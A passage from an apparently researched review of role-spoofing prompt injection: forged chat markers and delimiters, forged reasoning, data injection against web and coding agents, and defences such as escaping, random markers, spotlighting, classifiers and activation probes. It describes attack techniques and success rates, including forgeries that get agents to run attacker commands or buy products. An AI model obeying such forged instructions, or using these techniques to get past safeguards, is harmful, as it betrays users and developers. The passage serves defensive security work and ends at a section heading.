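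Two layers and an invented vocabulary are a long way from a commercial model, so Edelman and colleagues repeated the idea on Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist forged markers. They then gave both the "Who Said What" question with attacks that neither copy had seen. The figures show how often each model named the right source:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
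|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Misleading content | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Other imitation markers | 0.0% | 36.2% | 100.0% |

Resistance to one cue transferred poorly to the other. The 36.2% came from a few of the marker styles, and training on forged markers gave no protection against misleading content. This could explain why developers' models resist many ordinary injections but remain vulnerable to role spoofing.

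The last column shows that training on four styles of forged marker was enough for the model to resist seven new ones, including Qwen's own. This is more encouraging than Edelman and colleagues' discussion suggests. They accept that developers may solve these particular forgeries with more training data, but they expect the approach to be brittle against new ones. The experiment did not train one model against both cues, which is the obvious next step. It also tested only whether the model could say where text came from, and an agent that answers correctly may still act on the text.

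### Writing style as a source of authority

Ye and colleagues looked for the same failure in models' internal states. They built role probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal state at each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to that token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each role's genuine tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

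The team then wrapped real user messages in tool tags and gave them to four open-weight models. Despite the tags, the probes gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from a user, and never more than a 20% probability that it was tool output. In a separate example on gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside user tags.

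Style also affected what models did. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Ye's team added forged reasoning to users' messages. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time with the plain requests or standard jailbreaks, but about 60% of the time with the forged reasoning. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). When another model reworded the forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

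To test agents, the researchers put the same command to leak a file inside 212 different wrappers and hid the wrapped commands in web pages. Some wrappers stated in plain English that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the lowest user scores from the probes, and 70% when it had the highest. Wrappers that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by user score, so a plain sentence can have the same effect as a delimiter.

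Ye and colleagues conclude that cues an attacker can control override the role tags. Edelman's results support this for some models, including the original Qwen3.5-27B, which failed every misleading-content test, but the conclusion fits Gemini 3.6 Flash much less well. Ye's probes covered only four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it seems too strong to say that style overrides role tags as a general rule.

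A probe can also detect information about a piece of text at a stage where that information has little effect on what the model does. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models represent the difference between a command to carry out and the same command in a note to summarise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B, even after the team reversed the usual link between quotation marks and quoted data. But when the team altered the model's state along the direction representing this difference, the model's choice of tool never changed at layers 8 to 16, while at layers 18 to 22 it changed in 82% to 98% of cases.

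### Position and message boundaries

An instruction's place in the prompt also matters, even when there are no forged delimiters. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models mutually incompatible instructions, such as two capitalisation rules for the same field name. They kept the wording fixed, varied how they presented each instruction, and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

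When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first line 72.42–94.66% of the time, depending on the model and whether its reasoning was switched on. Splitting the lines into separate messages lowered that range to 22.95–62.65%.

This suggests another reason why a forged boundary could help an attacker. If the email assistant puts the developer's request and the email in one message, the model is more likely to follow the request because it comes first. A forged boundary might make the model treat the end of the email as a later message, and Qwen 3 usually follows the later message. However, Laddha and colleagues used only genuine boundaries, so this is a guess.

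They also found that the system role protects a policy less than developers might expect. A policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines on every Qwen model. On OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, it won 62.94% and 75.73% of conflicts, perhaps because OpenAI trained them to rank developer messages above user messages. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often from the system message than from a user message with the same words and label. The tool definitions may be partly responsible, since the templates also put them in the system message. The effect disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no tools. Similarly, Ye's probes showed that the further a token was from the start of the prompt, the less the model represented it as system text. Inserting real system tags made no difference.

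### How much the imitation markers add

Forged user messages usually combine markers, style and position, which makes it hard to tell how much the markers contribute. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) compared injections with and without forged markers. The plain version put an urgent order to ignore earlier instructions in a tool result, followed by the attacker's request. The forged version put the order in a fake system turn and the request in a fake user turn, using the target model's own chat format. Across six open-weight models, the plain version succeeded an average of 5.18% of the time on AgentDojo, while the forged version succeeded 32.05% of the time. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool, the averages were 15.13% for the plain version and 45.90% for the forged one. The smallest gain on InjecAgent, 1.2 points, was on Grok-2, whose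 template has only weak role markers.

On three of the models, the team also replaced the letters of the forged template with Unicode characters that look almost the same to a person. The AgentDojo success rates were:

| Model | Plain injection | Model's own template | Template in lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.5% |

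The lookalike letters removed almost all the benefit, but in Yang and colleagues' test, full-width letters barely weakened a forged user turn. Their forgery was in a user's message, under a prompt with no warning, where most models already followed the bare instruction. Chang's forgery was in a tool result, where the bare instruction rarely worked, so a marker had to be much more convincing to make a difference.

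Chang and colleagues reached the models through hosted services, and their results do not show whether the template's markers arrived as control tokens or as ordinary text. Their lookalike version doesn't show this either, because it changes both the characters and the token numbers. Zhan and colleagues controlled the tokenizer, so they could test the two cases separately. On three of their four model families, forgeries were much weaker when the markers were ordinary text.

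That seems to contradict Edelman's AgentDojo table, in which a forgery in ordinary text worked about as well as a real user's request. Differences between the experiments probably explain this. Zhan's team tested open-weight models with a short, fixed forgery that presented the attacker's request as a system message. Edelman's team tested commercial models and imitated a whole exchange, ending with a request phrased as a user would phrase it. An attack with that much misleading content depends less on the markers. The measures of success also differ, since Edelman's ratio compares the forgery with a real user's request, whereas Zhan's gap compares two encodings of the same forgery. A forgery could therefore lose much of its strength without control tokens and still succeed almost as often as a real user's request.

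The choice of measurement explains another disagreement. Deng and colleagues split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B and reported no effect, because the probability of the attacker's tool call only fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan's team later applied the same split to the same model but counted completed attacks, and the success rate fell by 54 percentage points. Deng's measure started so close to its maximum that it could hardly show a difference.

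Even plain role labels can work better than imitation control markers, depending on the model. When Zhan's team attacked Llama-3.1-8B with roles written as ordinary words, such as "System:", the attack succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for control markers encoded as ordinary text. On Qwen3-8B, the labels succeeded 20.4% of the time and the markers 75.3%.

### What exact matching misses

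A filter that searches for a model's control strings can find exact copies, but many effective forgeries contain none. Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in their forged templates, and the altered versions still worked better than plain injections on all three models tested. Zhan's team capitalised the first letter of each marker after the tokenizer had stopped producing control tokens. The attacker's score fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but by less than 10 on each of the other four models. On those four, a filter that blocks only the correct spelling still lets through altered spellings that work about as well.

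The list of strings would also have to include other companies' formats. Chang's team attacked GPT-4o, whose template is not public, with the template of gpt-oss, and the success rate on AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 40.1%. Grok-2's template raised the rate on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more resistant, with no borrowed template raising the success rate above 10.3%. An attacker who doesn't know which model an application uses can combine several templates in one forgery. These combined forgeries also beat plain injections in Chang's tests.

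Some forgeries contain no delimiter text. A customer can write that the next paragraph comes from the support team, or just write like a support worker. *SoK* also lists counterfeit replies from the assistant, which make a task look finished. A filter could search for wider patterns, such as any line that starts with "User:", but it would then flag every customer who pastes in a transcript of an earlier chat. Although an exact match is good evidence that an email contains delimiter text, finding no match is very weak evidence that the email is safe.

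The company also can't count on the model to report the problem. In Laddha's tests, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Those conflicts were harmless, and a model might flag an obvious attack more often. Still, a support worker who reads a summary of the refund email will probably see a confident statement that a refund was approved, with no sign that the model received conflicting instructions.

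*SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, applies fixed rules to remove forged role headers and chat turns from tool results, along with the text inside the forged turns. These rules have the same weakness as any other list of patterns, but the defence also ties trust to the first user message, so a forged user turn that gets past the rules never becomes a trusted source. The application can do this because it received the real request separately and doesn't need the model to identify the sender. In a longer chat, where the real user keeps adding requests, the application would have to keep a record of which messages came from the user.

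## Escaping and random markers around untrusted text

The developer's email tags are ordinary text, so fixing the tokenizer doesn't protect them. The code that builds the prompt has to do that, either by altering the email so that it no longer contains the closing tag or by putting a random string in the tag so that the sender doesn't know what to copy. Either method stops an exact copy, but lookalikes are harder to stop.

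### Raw and escaped slots

Most applications build prompts from a template, which is fixed text with slots for changing content. The refund email breaks out when the program inserts it into its slot. In Handlebars, a popular template language that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework supports, developers mark a slot with either two or three curly braces. Two braces apply HTML escaping, which rewrites the characters that have a special meaning in web pages, while three insert the text unchanged.

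HTML escaping turns an angle bracket into a short code, so the forged closing tag in the refund email would no longer match the real one. But it doesn't change square brackets, colons or hash marks, which developers also use in delimiters. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) compared raw and escaped slots in seven styles of prompt, using forged turns in the same style as the prompt's own. The 5,760 trials covered 16 scenarios, four models and two attacks. One attack told the model to abandon its task and print a code word, and the other told it to reveal a secret. The table shows how many of each style's markers survive escaping, and how often GPT-4o mini printed the code word.

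| Style of delimiter | Markers that survive escaping | Raw slot | Escaped slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare instruction) | n/a | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 format | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 format | 0% | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | 0% | 94% | 75% |

Escaping lowered the attack's success rate only for the styles whose markers it changed. The attack with XML tags, the style closest to the email assistant's own, still worked 75% of the time after escaping. The bare instruction worked about 90% of the time, so the attacker hardly needed a valid tag.

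The model mattered far more than the number of braces. Across all seven styles, escaping lowered the rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini, from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 never printed the code word, with or without escaping. These are all small or old models, and each percentage in the table comes from only 48 trials.

Rashidi sent each prompt as a single user message, so the markers arrived as ordinary text. On a server that turns them into control tokens, a raw slot would probably be more dangerous. Rashidi advises leaving escaping on and also neutralising the delimiters that the prompt uses. A developer can check a template by passing each delimiter through the slot and seeing whether it comes out unchanged. Other template languages escape different characters, so the result for Handlebars may not apply to them.

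### Filters for known delimiters

A filter can remove the application's own delimiters from untrusted text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) combines such a filter with a model trained to ignore instructions in the data. The filter deletes the five strings that StruQ reserves for its delimiters, and repeats the search until the text no longer changes. A single pass is not enough because deleting a string joins the text on either side of it, which can create a new copy of the same string.

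StruQ's filter also deletes double hash marks, because Chen and colleagues found that attackers could use them in place of a reserved delimiter with some success. Deleting them damages harmless text, much as stripping control tokens does, because many people use them for headings.

*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, keeps suspicious text visible to reviewers. It puts a label in front of any line that starts with a role name such as "system:", so that the line looks like a quotation. It also inserts an invisible character before a line of three backticks, which would otherwise close a block of quoted code, though a model might still treat that line as the end of the block.

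In StruQ's tests, forged delimiters didn't have to match the real ones exactly to work on an undefended model. On Llama-7B, an attack with the real delimiters succeeded 96% of the time. Variants that changed the number of hash marks, the capitals or the punctuation, or added a typo, succeeded 85% to 92% of the time. Replacing the words in the delimiters with similar ones lowered the rate to 61%. After StruQ's training, none of these variants succeeded more than 1% of the time. The filter let most of them through, so the training was mainly responsible for stopping them.

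In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which use the results of earlier attempts to improve the next one. Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried. Most of the successful attacks on StruQ and similar trained defences impersonated system prompts.

### A new marker for every request

Senders can only copy delimiters they know, so an application can generate a random string for each request, put it in the opening and closing email tags, and tell the model that the email ends only at the closing tag containing that string. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* recommends this for untrusted data and advises developers against relying on fixed symbols such as triple quotation marks. AWS's *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks* also recommends random tags, but around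 the instructions. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of phishing detection, proposes putting unpredictable identifiers around the content of suspicious web pages.

The source code of OpenSkyNet, a project based on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, contains a working example. For each email or web page, OpenSkyNet's *external-content.ts* generates eight random bytes and writes them into the opening and closing markers as 16 hexadecimal digits. Eight bytes are 64 bits, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, equally likely markers. The probability that at least one of n guesses is right is approximately n ÷ 2⁶⁴. For a million guesses, this gives

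10⁶ ÷ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 5 in 100 trillion. It makes practically no difference whether the sender puts all the guesses in one email or spreads them over a million.

Shorter markers are much easier to guess. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability that a single guess succeeds as 1 ÷ Nᵏ, where N is the number of possible characters and k is the marker's length. Five characters from a set of 32 allow about 34 million markers, so an attacker who makes a million guesses has about a 3% chance of finding the right one. That might be too high for an assistant that accepts long emails from anyone.

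The calculation also assumes that attackers can't predict the marker and that the application never reuses it. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) compares fresh markers with an earlier method that picks from a public pool of 84. Dorzhiev and Liu make each fresh marker by hashing the time, a session number and 16 random bytes, then keeping 96 bits of the result. Nearly all the protection comes from the random bytes, since an attacker might work out the time.

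On Llama-3.3-70B, the fresh markers lowered the success rate of one disguised, urgent-sounding instruction from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack's success rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. Secrecy may not explain even the first result, because the attack used the same text every time and no marker leaked in any of these runs. The new markers were also long and labelled "BEGIN" and "END", which may have helped the model identify the untrusted text.

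### Markers that only look right

A random marker doesn't stop an attacker from imitating the closing tag. If the refund email contains a closing tag with a made-up number, or with no number, the model may still treat the next sentence as if the company wrote it.

OpenSkyNet's code therefore also looks for imitations of the marker, which, according to a comment in the code, models "may still parse" as trusted. It removes several invisible characters and converts full-width letters and 28 unusual kinds of bracket to their plain equivalents. It then searches for the marker's name, with spaces or underscores between the words and with any identifier or none, and replaces each match with a placeholder.

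The code cleans the body of an email this way but inserts the sender's name and the subject line unchanged. Both need the same treatment, since the sender usually controls them too. OpenClaw's documentation describes a broader filter that also strips several model families' control strings from the content and its metadata. But OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes this filter as closing one specific bypass and recommends limiting what the assistant can do.

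No list of imitations will be complete, and some forgeries contain no delimiter text. The random marker still stops the one forgery that would be identical to the real boundary. It also adds little overhead and, unlike stripping, doesn't alter the customer's text.

### The marker as a tripwire

A fixed tag in an email is weak evidence of an attack. The customer who builds websites, for example, typed the closing email tag to report a bug. A random marker is much stronger evidence because nobody outside the company should have seen it. If an email contains a marker from an earlier request, that marker has leaked.

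The application has to keep a list of old markers to notice this, because it creates the new one after the email arrives. At 100,000 emails a day, it would issue 36.5 million markers a year. An unrelated string of 16 random hexadecimal digits would have about a 2 in a trillion chance of matching one of them, so false matches should almost never happen.

A match proves that a marker leaked, but the sender may be innocent. If the assistant once copied its marker into a reply, the customer's email program will probably quote that reply in their next message. A marker from someone else's request is more suspicious, and so is an old marker placed just before a new instruction. The old marker doesn't reveal the current one, but placing it there suggests that the sender is trying to forge the boundary. An agent that fetches web pages during a request should also check them for the current marker.

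Dorzhiev and Liu recommend that the application also check the model's replies for anything shaped like a marker before sending them. When they told Llama-3.3-70B to repeat its boundary markers, it did so in all 30 attempts, whether the markers came from the pool or were new. An attacker could reuse a leaked marker in later requests only if it came from the pool.

Such checks can work well because they don't depend on the model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A search for the exact marker would still miss it if the model reversed or encoded it.

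A tripwire will miss most attacks, including the original refund email, which neither contains an old marker nor asks for the current one. Some researchers have tried to use secret strings to detect any injection. Data Sentinel, for example, tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats that as a sign of an attack. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time.

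### Spotlighting and later tests

Random tags mark only the ends of a document. Hines and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, wanted to remind the model throughout the document that the text was untrusted. They called their approach spotlighting and tested three versions, each with an explanation in the system prompt:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** replaces the spaces between words with a special character.
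- **Encoding** converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode.

The test used 1,000 documents that told the model to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, from around 60%. In a summarisation task, datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding to 0.0%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did its ordinary tasks much worse when the text was encoded, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against plain delimiting because anyone who learned the delimiters could copy them.

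Google later tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it worked mainly by breaking the attacker's phrases into unfamiliar tokens. If so, the model may not have become better at recognising where the text came from, and an attacker might succeed by finding phrases that still work when broken up.

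Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could bypass spotlighting. The standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in a separate competition also found 265 successful attacks. The organisers of LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, included spotlighting among the defences.

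Spotlighting also seems to add little to newer models' existing resistance. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested spotlighting against attacks that tamper with the model's task instead of replacing it. With spotlighting, the attack success rate fell from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20.6% to 18.6% on Claude Sonnet 4, and from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1. On Kimi K2.5, it rose from 17.4% to 17.5%.

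Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget. An assistant that replies automatically gives attackers feedback, so these adaptive tests are a better guide to its robustness than the original spotlighting results.

### Forged data without forged instructions

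Delimiters also separate trusted and untrusted information within a tool result. When an agent opens an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that text in the body can imitate the trusted fields. It might contain what looks like a second email from the user's colleague. The agent then continues the user's task but relies on false data.

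The researchers demonstrated the attack on several commercial agents:

- **Web agents.** Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser gave each button on a page a predictable number. A fake product review could describe a "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent that tried to read more reviews would buy the product.
- **Coding agents.** In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a comment on GitHub could forge the name of a project's maintainer and persuade the agent to run the attacker's command. A forged tool result could also make the agent approve code that it had never reviewed.

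The coding agents asked the user for permission, but their explanations relied on the forged information, so the user had little reason to refuse. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack on web agents because it gave page elements random identifiers.

The forged structure did not have to be valid for the attack to work. JSON tools put a backslash before any quotation mark inside a field, so a conventional parser treats the mark as text. GPT-5.2 still returned the attacker's data 41.8% of the time when the forgery used these escaped quotation marks. Curly quotation marks worked 43.3% of the time and dollar signs 38.8%. Choi and colleagues had more success when the forgery formed a complete object, such as a whole email, than when it contained only a few loose fields.

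They then tested two defences on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Randomisation added a six-character code to the name of every JSON field, or replaced the number of each web page element with such a code. Sanitisation deleted quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from the untrusted fields. Utility is the share of questions the models answered correctly when there was no attack.

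| Data and defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, no defence | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% |
| JSON, randomisation | 0.0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% |
| JSON, sanitisation | 0.0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% |
| Web page, no defence | 33.3–100.0% | 97.8–100.0% |
| Web page, randomisation | 0.0% | 97.8–100.0% |
| Web page, sanitisation | 0.0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

The ranges cover the six models, and the randomisation figures are for attackers who did not guess the code. Sanitisation reduced utility because it also damaged web addresses, file paths and other text that the models needed. Randomisation was clearly better on web pages and usually better on JSON, although Claude Opus 4.5's utility on JSON fell from 81.2% to 74.1%.

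The codes on web pages had to stay secret. When the researchers gave the attacker the correct code, the attack succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, and on four of the models it succeeded more often than with no defence. If the codes use lowercase letters and digits, as in the researchers' example, an attacker making a million guesses would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of finding a particular code. A longer code would be safer and add little to the prompt.

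With JSON, by contrast, the attack succeeded at most 3.0% of the time even when it used the correct code, so something other than secrecy must have protected the models. The extra instruction to trust only fields with the correct code may have protected them by making them pay more attention to the structure.

Randomisation was less effective in full agent tasks. The team added 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on GPT-5.2:

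| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Randomisation | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL Strict, which tracks where data came from | 0.0% | 36.5% |

With no added defence, ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but this resistance did not carry over to forged data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, an injection classifier, detected none of the 108 attacks.

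The attacks that still worked against randomisation mostly added a false item to a list. For example, when a user asked for the total of their transactions, the agent included a fake transaction even though its fields had the wrong code. An application could avoid this by calculating the total from the bank's original data in ordinary program code. The email assistant can take the sender's address directly from the mail server and display it beside the summary, so that nothing in the email body can change it.

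## Detectors and false alarms

Randomising a marker or fixing a tokenizer makes forgeries less effective, but neither records attempts. That requires a detector, which takes a single piece of text, such as an email, and either flags it or gives it a score that the application compares with a threshold. Developers build detectors in four main ways, all of which can flag innocent text: searching for known strings, training a small classifier on examples, prompting a language model to classify the text, or measuring the internal state of the model that is processing it.

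### Searching for strings

A string matcher searches an email for delimiters from a list. It returns a yes or no, along with the matched text and its position, so a reviewer can check an alert in seconds.

The matcher should first normalise the text, which means converting variants of a character into a single form. Unicode's NFKC form turns full-width letters and brackets into ordinary ones. It doesn't remove zero-width characters or convert Cyrillic letters into the Latin letters they resemble, so the matcher needs extra rules for both. NFKC also changes harmless text (for example, "m²" becomes "m2"), so it makes sense to search a normalised copy and leave the customer's email unchanged.

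Misspelled markers and forgeries in plain English still get through, and broader patterns flag more innocent text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a set of keywords and patterns for prompt injection in general, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. On an ordinary test set, the patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. They also flagged 22.9% of 1,472 innocent prompts that discussed security or AI.

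### Trained text classifiers

A trained classifier also takes only the text as input. It is usually a small language model trained on thousands of labelled examples, and it gives the text a score between 0 and 1. Unlike a list of strings, it can recognise wording that nobody wrote down in advance. It can also learn to handle disguised characters. The two neural classifiers that Shire and Kim trained caught about 99% of attacks that used number-for-letter swaps, lookalike letters or zero-width characters, although their training data included the same tricks.

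The false alarms are a bigger problem. Shire and Kim trained the first three of the seven detectors in the table. The other four are ready-made products at their default settings, so comparing the two groups isn't quite fair. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and a score of 1 is perfect. The last column covers innocent security prompts that the researchers wrapped in JSON, buried in longer text or put behind a prefix that resembles a system prompt.

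| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Innocent security prompts flagged | Reformatted security prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.966 | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18.0% | 22.2% |

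The DeBERTa-v3 classifier had a false positive rate of 1.2% on ordinary prompts. Shire and Kim chose the security prompts to be difficult, so the higher rates on those prompts don't predict the rate in a normal inbox. They are still relevant to delimiters, because a customer who quotes a tag or pastes in JSON is sending roughly the kind of text these classifiers handle badly.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem of false alarms on innocent security prompts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three classifiers they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the 872 innocent security prompts from public sources. The lowest average false alarm rate for any of the three was 22.6%. In one training run of DeBERTa-v3, 32.1% of these prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so they were not borderline cases.

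Adding harmless prompts that resembled attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own test prompts, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. A company that checks its detector only against examples from its own staff could easily overestimate how much such training helps.

Long inputs also cause problems for detectors. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long inputs, using an attack that falsely claims authority. The table shows six of the nine. PIShield and Attention Tracker use a model's internal state, and the other four are text classifiers.

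| Detector | Innocent papers flagged | Attacks in papers caught | Innocent CVs flagged | Attacks in CVs caught | Innocent email inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% | 38% | 0% | 58% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 100% | 41% | 100% | 95% |
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 97% | 35% | 100% | 43% |
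| PIShield | 0% | 66% | 0% | 55% | 0% |

A detector's detection rate and false alarm rate mean little separately, since flagging everything catches every attack and flagging nothing avoids every false alarm. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 95% of the innocent email inputs in this benchmark, while in Shire and Kim's test of shorter prompts it flagged few innocent prompts but missed most of the attacks. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so length may not fully explain the difference in results. Even so, a score from a test of single sentences is a poor guide for a company that summarises long email threads.

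### Asking a language model

A judge is a language model that receives the suspicious text and a question about it, such as whether the writer is posing as someone else. It returns a verdict and sometimes a reason. In principle, a judge can distinguish the refund email from the web developer's complaint about a stray tag, because it can take into account the purpose of the rest of the email.

Llama Guard 3-1B, from the first table, is a small judge of this kind. It caught 42% of the attacks, but Meta trained it to recognise unsafe content in general, so a larger model given a specific question might do much better. Each check requires another model call, and the judge has to process the attacker's text, which can contain instructions for the judge.

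Edelman and colleagues tried to detect forgeries by asking the model that had received the text. At the end of a conversation, they added a user message that quoted part of a tool result and asked whether the user had sent it. A model that wrongly said yes had presumably mistaken the passage for a user's message. In 1,000 conversations per condition, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B always answered correctly when the tool result was clean and incorrectly when it contained the forgery, so the method caught every forgery and raised no false alarms.

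The researchers then added one sentence to the forged tool result, telling the model to attribute every message to a tool if asked. Detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. Asking about every passage would also take too much computing to be practical, even against attackers who don't know about the method.

Data Sentinel treats a model's failure to repeat a secret key as a sign of attack, rather than asking the model whether the input is an attack. In the tests for *LongPIBench*, it wrongly flagged 77% of the clean email inputs and at least 99% of the clean papers and CVs. The length of a document alone may cause the model to fail to repeat the key.

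### Role probes

A company that runs its own model can also inspect the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces for each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, which takes very little computation compared with running the model. Ye and colleagues used role probes to study role confusion but left open whether the probes could work as detectors.

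Edelman and colleagues built a detector that doesn't need a definition of what an attack looks like. It compares the role indicated by the model's activations with each message's true role, which text classifiers don't use. The true role is available because the server assembles the prompt. If a passage came from a tool but the activations indicate that the model is treating it as a user's message, something in the passage probably caused the error.

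The detector works as follows:

1. The server identifies the tokens that belong to a tool result.
2. For each of those tokens, the probe combines the activations from every layer into a list hᵢ and computes a score, sᵢ = w · hᵢ + b, where w and b are the learned weights. A high score means that the model represents the token as something other than tool output.
3. The detector takes the highest score in the tool result and flags the result if

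max(sᵢ) > τ,

where τ is the threshold.

Using the highest token score prevents an attacker from hiding a forgery in pages of harmless text, which would lower an average score. But a longer tool result has more tokens that could produce a stray high score.

Edelman's team generated training conversations with the model's genuine control tokens and a plausible order of turns, then filled every message with random tokens, so the data contained no attacks or readable sentences. The probe learned to separate tokens in tool messages from tokens in user and assistant messages. Each training run used 16 tokens from each of 86,650 conversations.

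The researchers were surprised that probes worked best when trained on random tokens. A probe trained on real conversations can learn that JSON usually comes from tools, and so identify the role from the text's style instead of from the model's internal representation of the role. Random text probably works better because it has no style, so the probe has to rely on that representation.

The team tested the probes on 2,156 clean runs from AgentDojo, their own office tasks and a public set of agent conversations. The attacks included seven kinds of forgery, ranging from text that only sounded like a user to complete imitations of the chat format. On both Gemma and Qwen, the probes could catch more than 99% of the attacks without flagging any clean runs. They also caught every forgery containing the sentence that had defeated the model's own answers.

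The role probes did better than all three alternatives the team tested at false positive rates below 1%. One alternative followed Ye's training method, and the team picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model. The other two learned directly from clean and injected conversations, and the one whose training attacks had no forged markers did worse.

The 99% covers only attacks that fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. On Gemma, this excluded almost half of the attacks from the team's own tasks. This is a sensible way to measure protection, since the excluded attacks did no damage. But a company that also wants to record failed attempts can't assume that the probe would catch them. The team also didn't test forgeries adapted to the probe, and other defences have done badly in such tests.

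As Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, role probes can't detect injections that involve no role spoofing. For example, a customer's email might openly ask the assistant to describe a refund as approved. If the assistant complies, it has followed the customer's instruction without mistaking the customer for anyone else. The forged data that Choi and colleagues studied would probably also go undetected, because a fake second email inside a tool result still looks like tool output.

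The email assistant would need a small redesign before it could use this detector. The application currently pastes each email into the same message as the user's request, so the server records all of that text as "user". If the model treats a forged sentence in the email as the user's, its activations match that record and there is no mismatch to detect. If the application delivered the email as a tool result instead, the same forgery would make the model's activations differ from the server's record.

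### Probes in Anthropic's products

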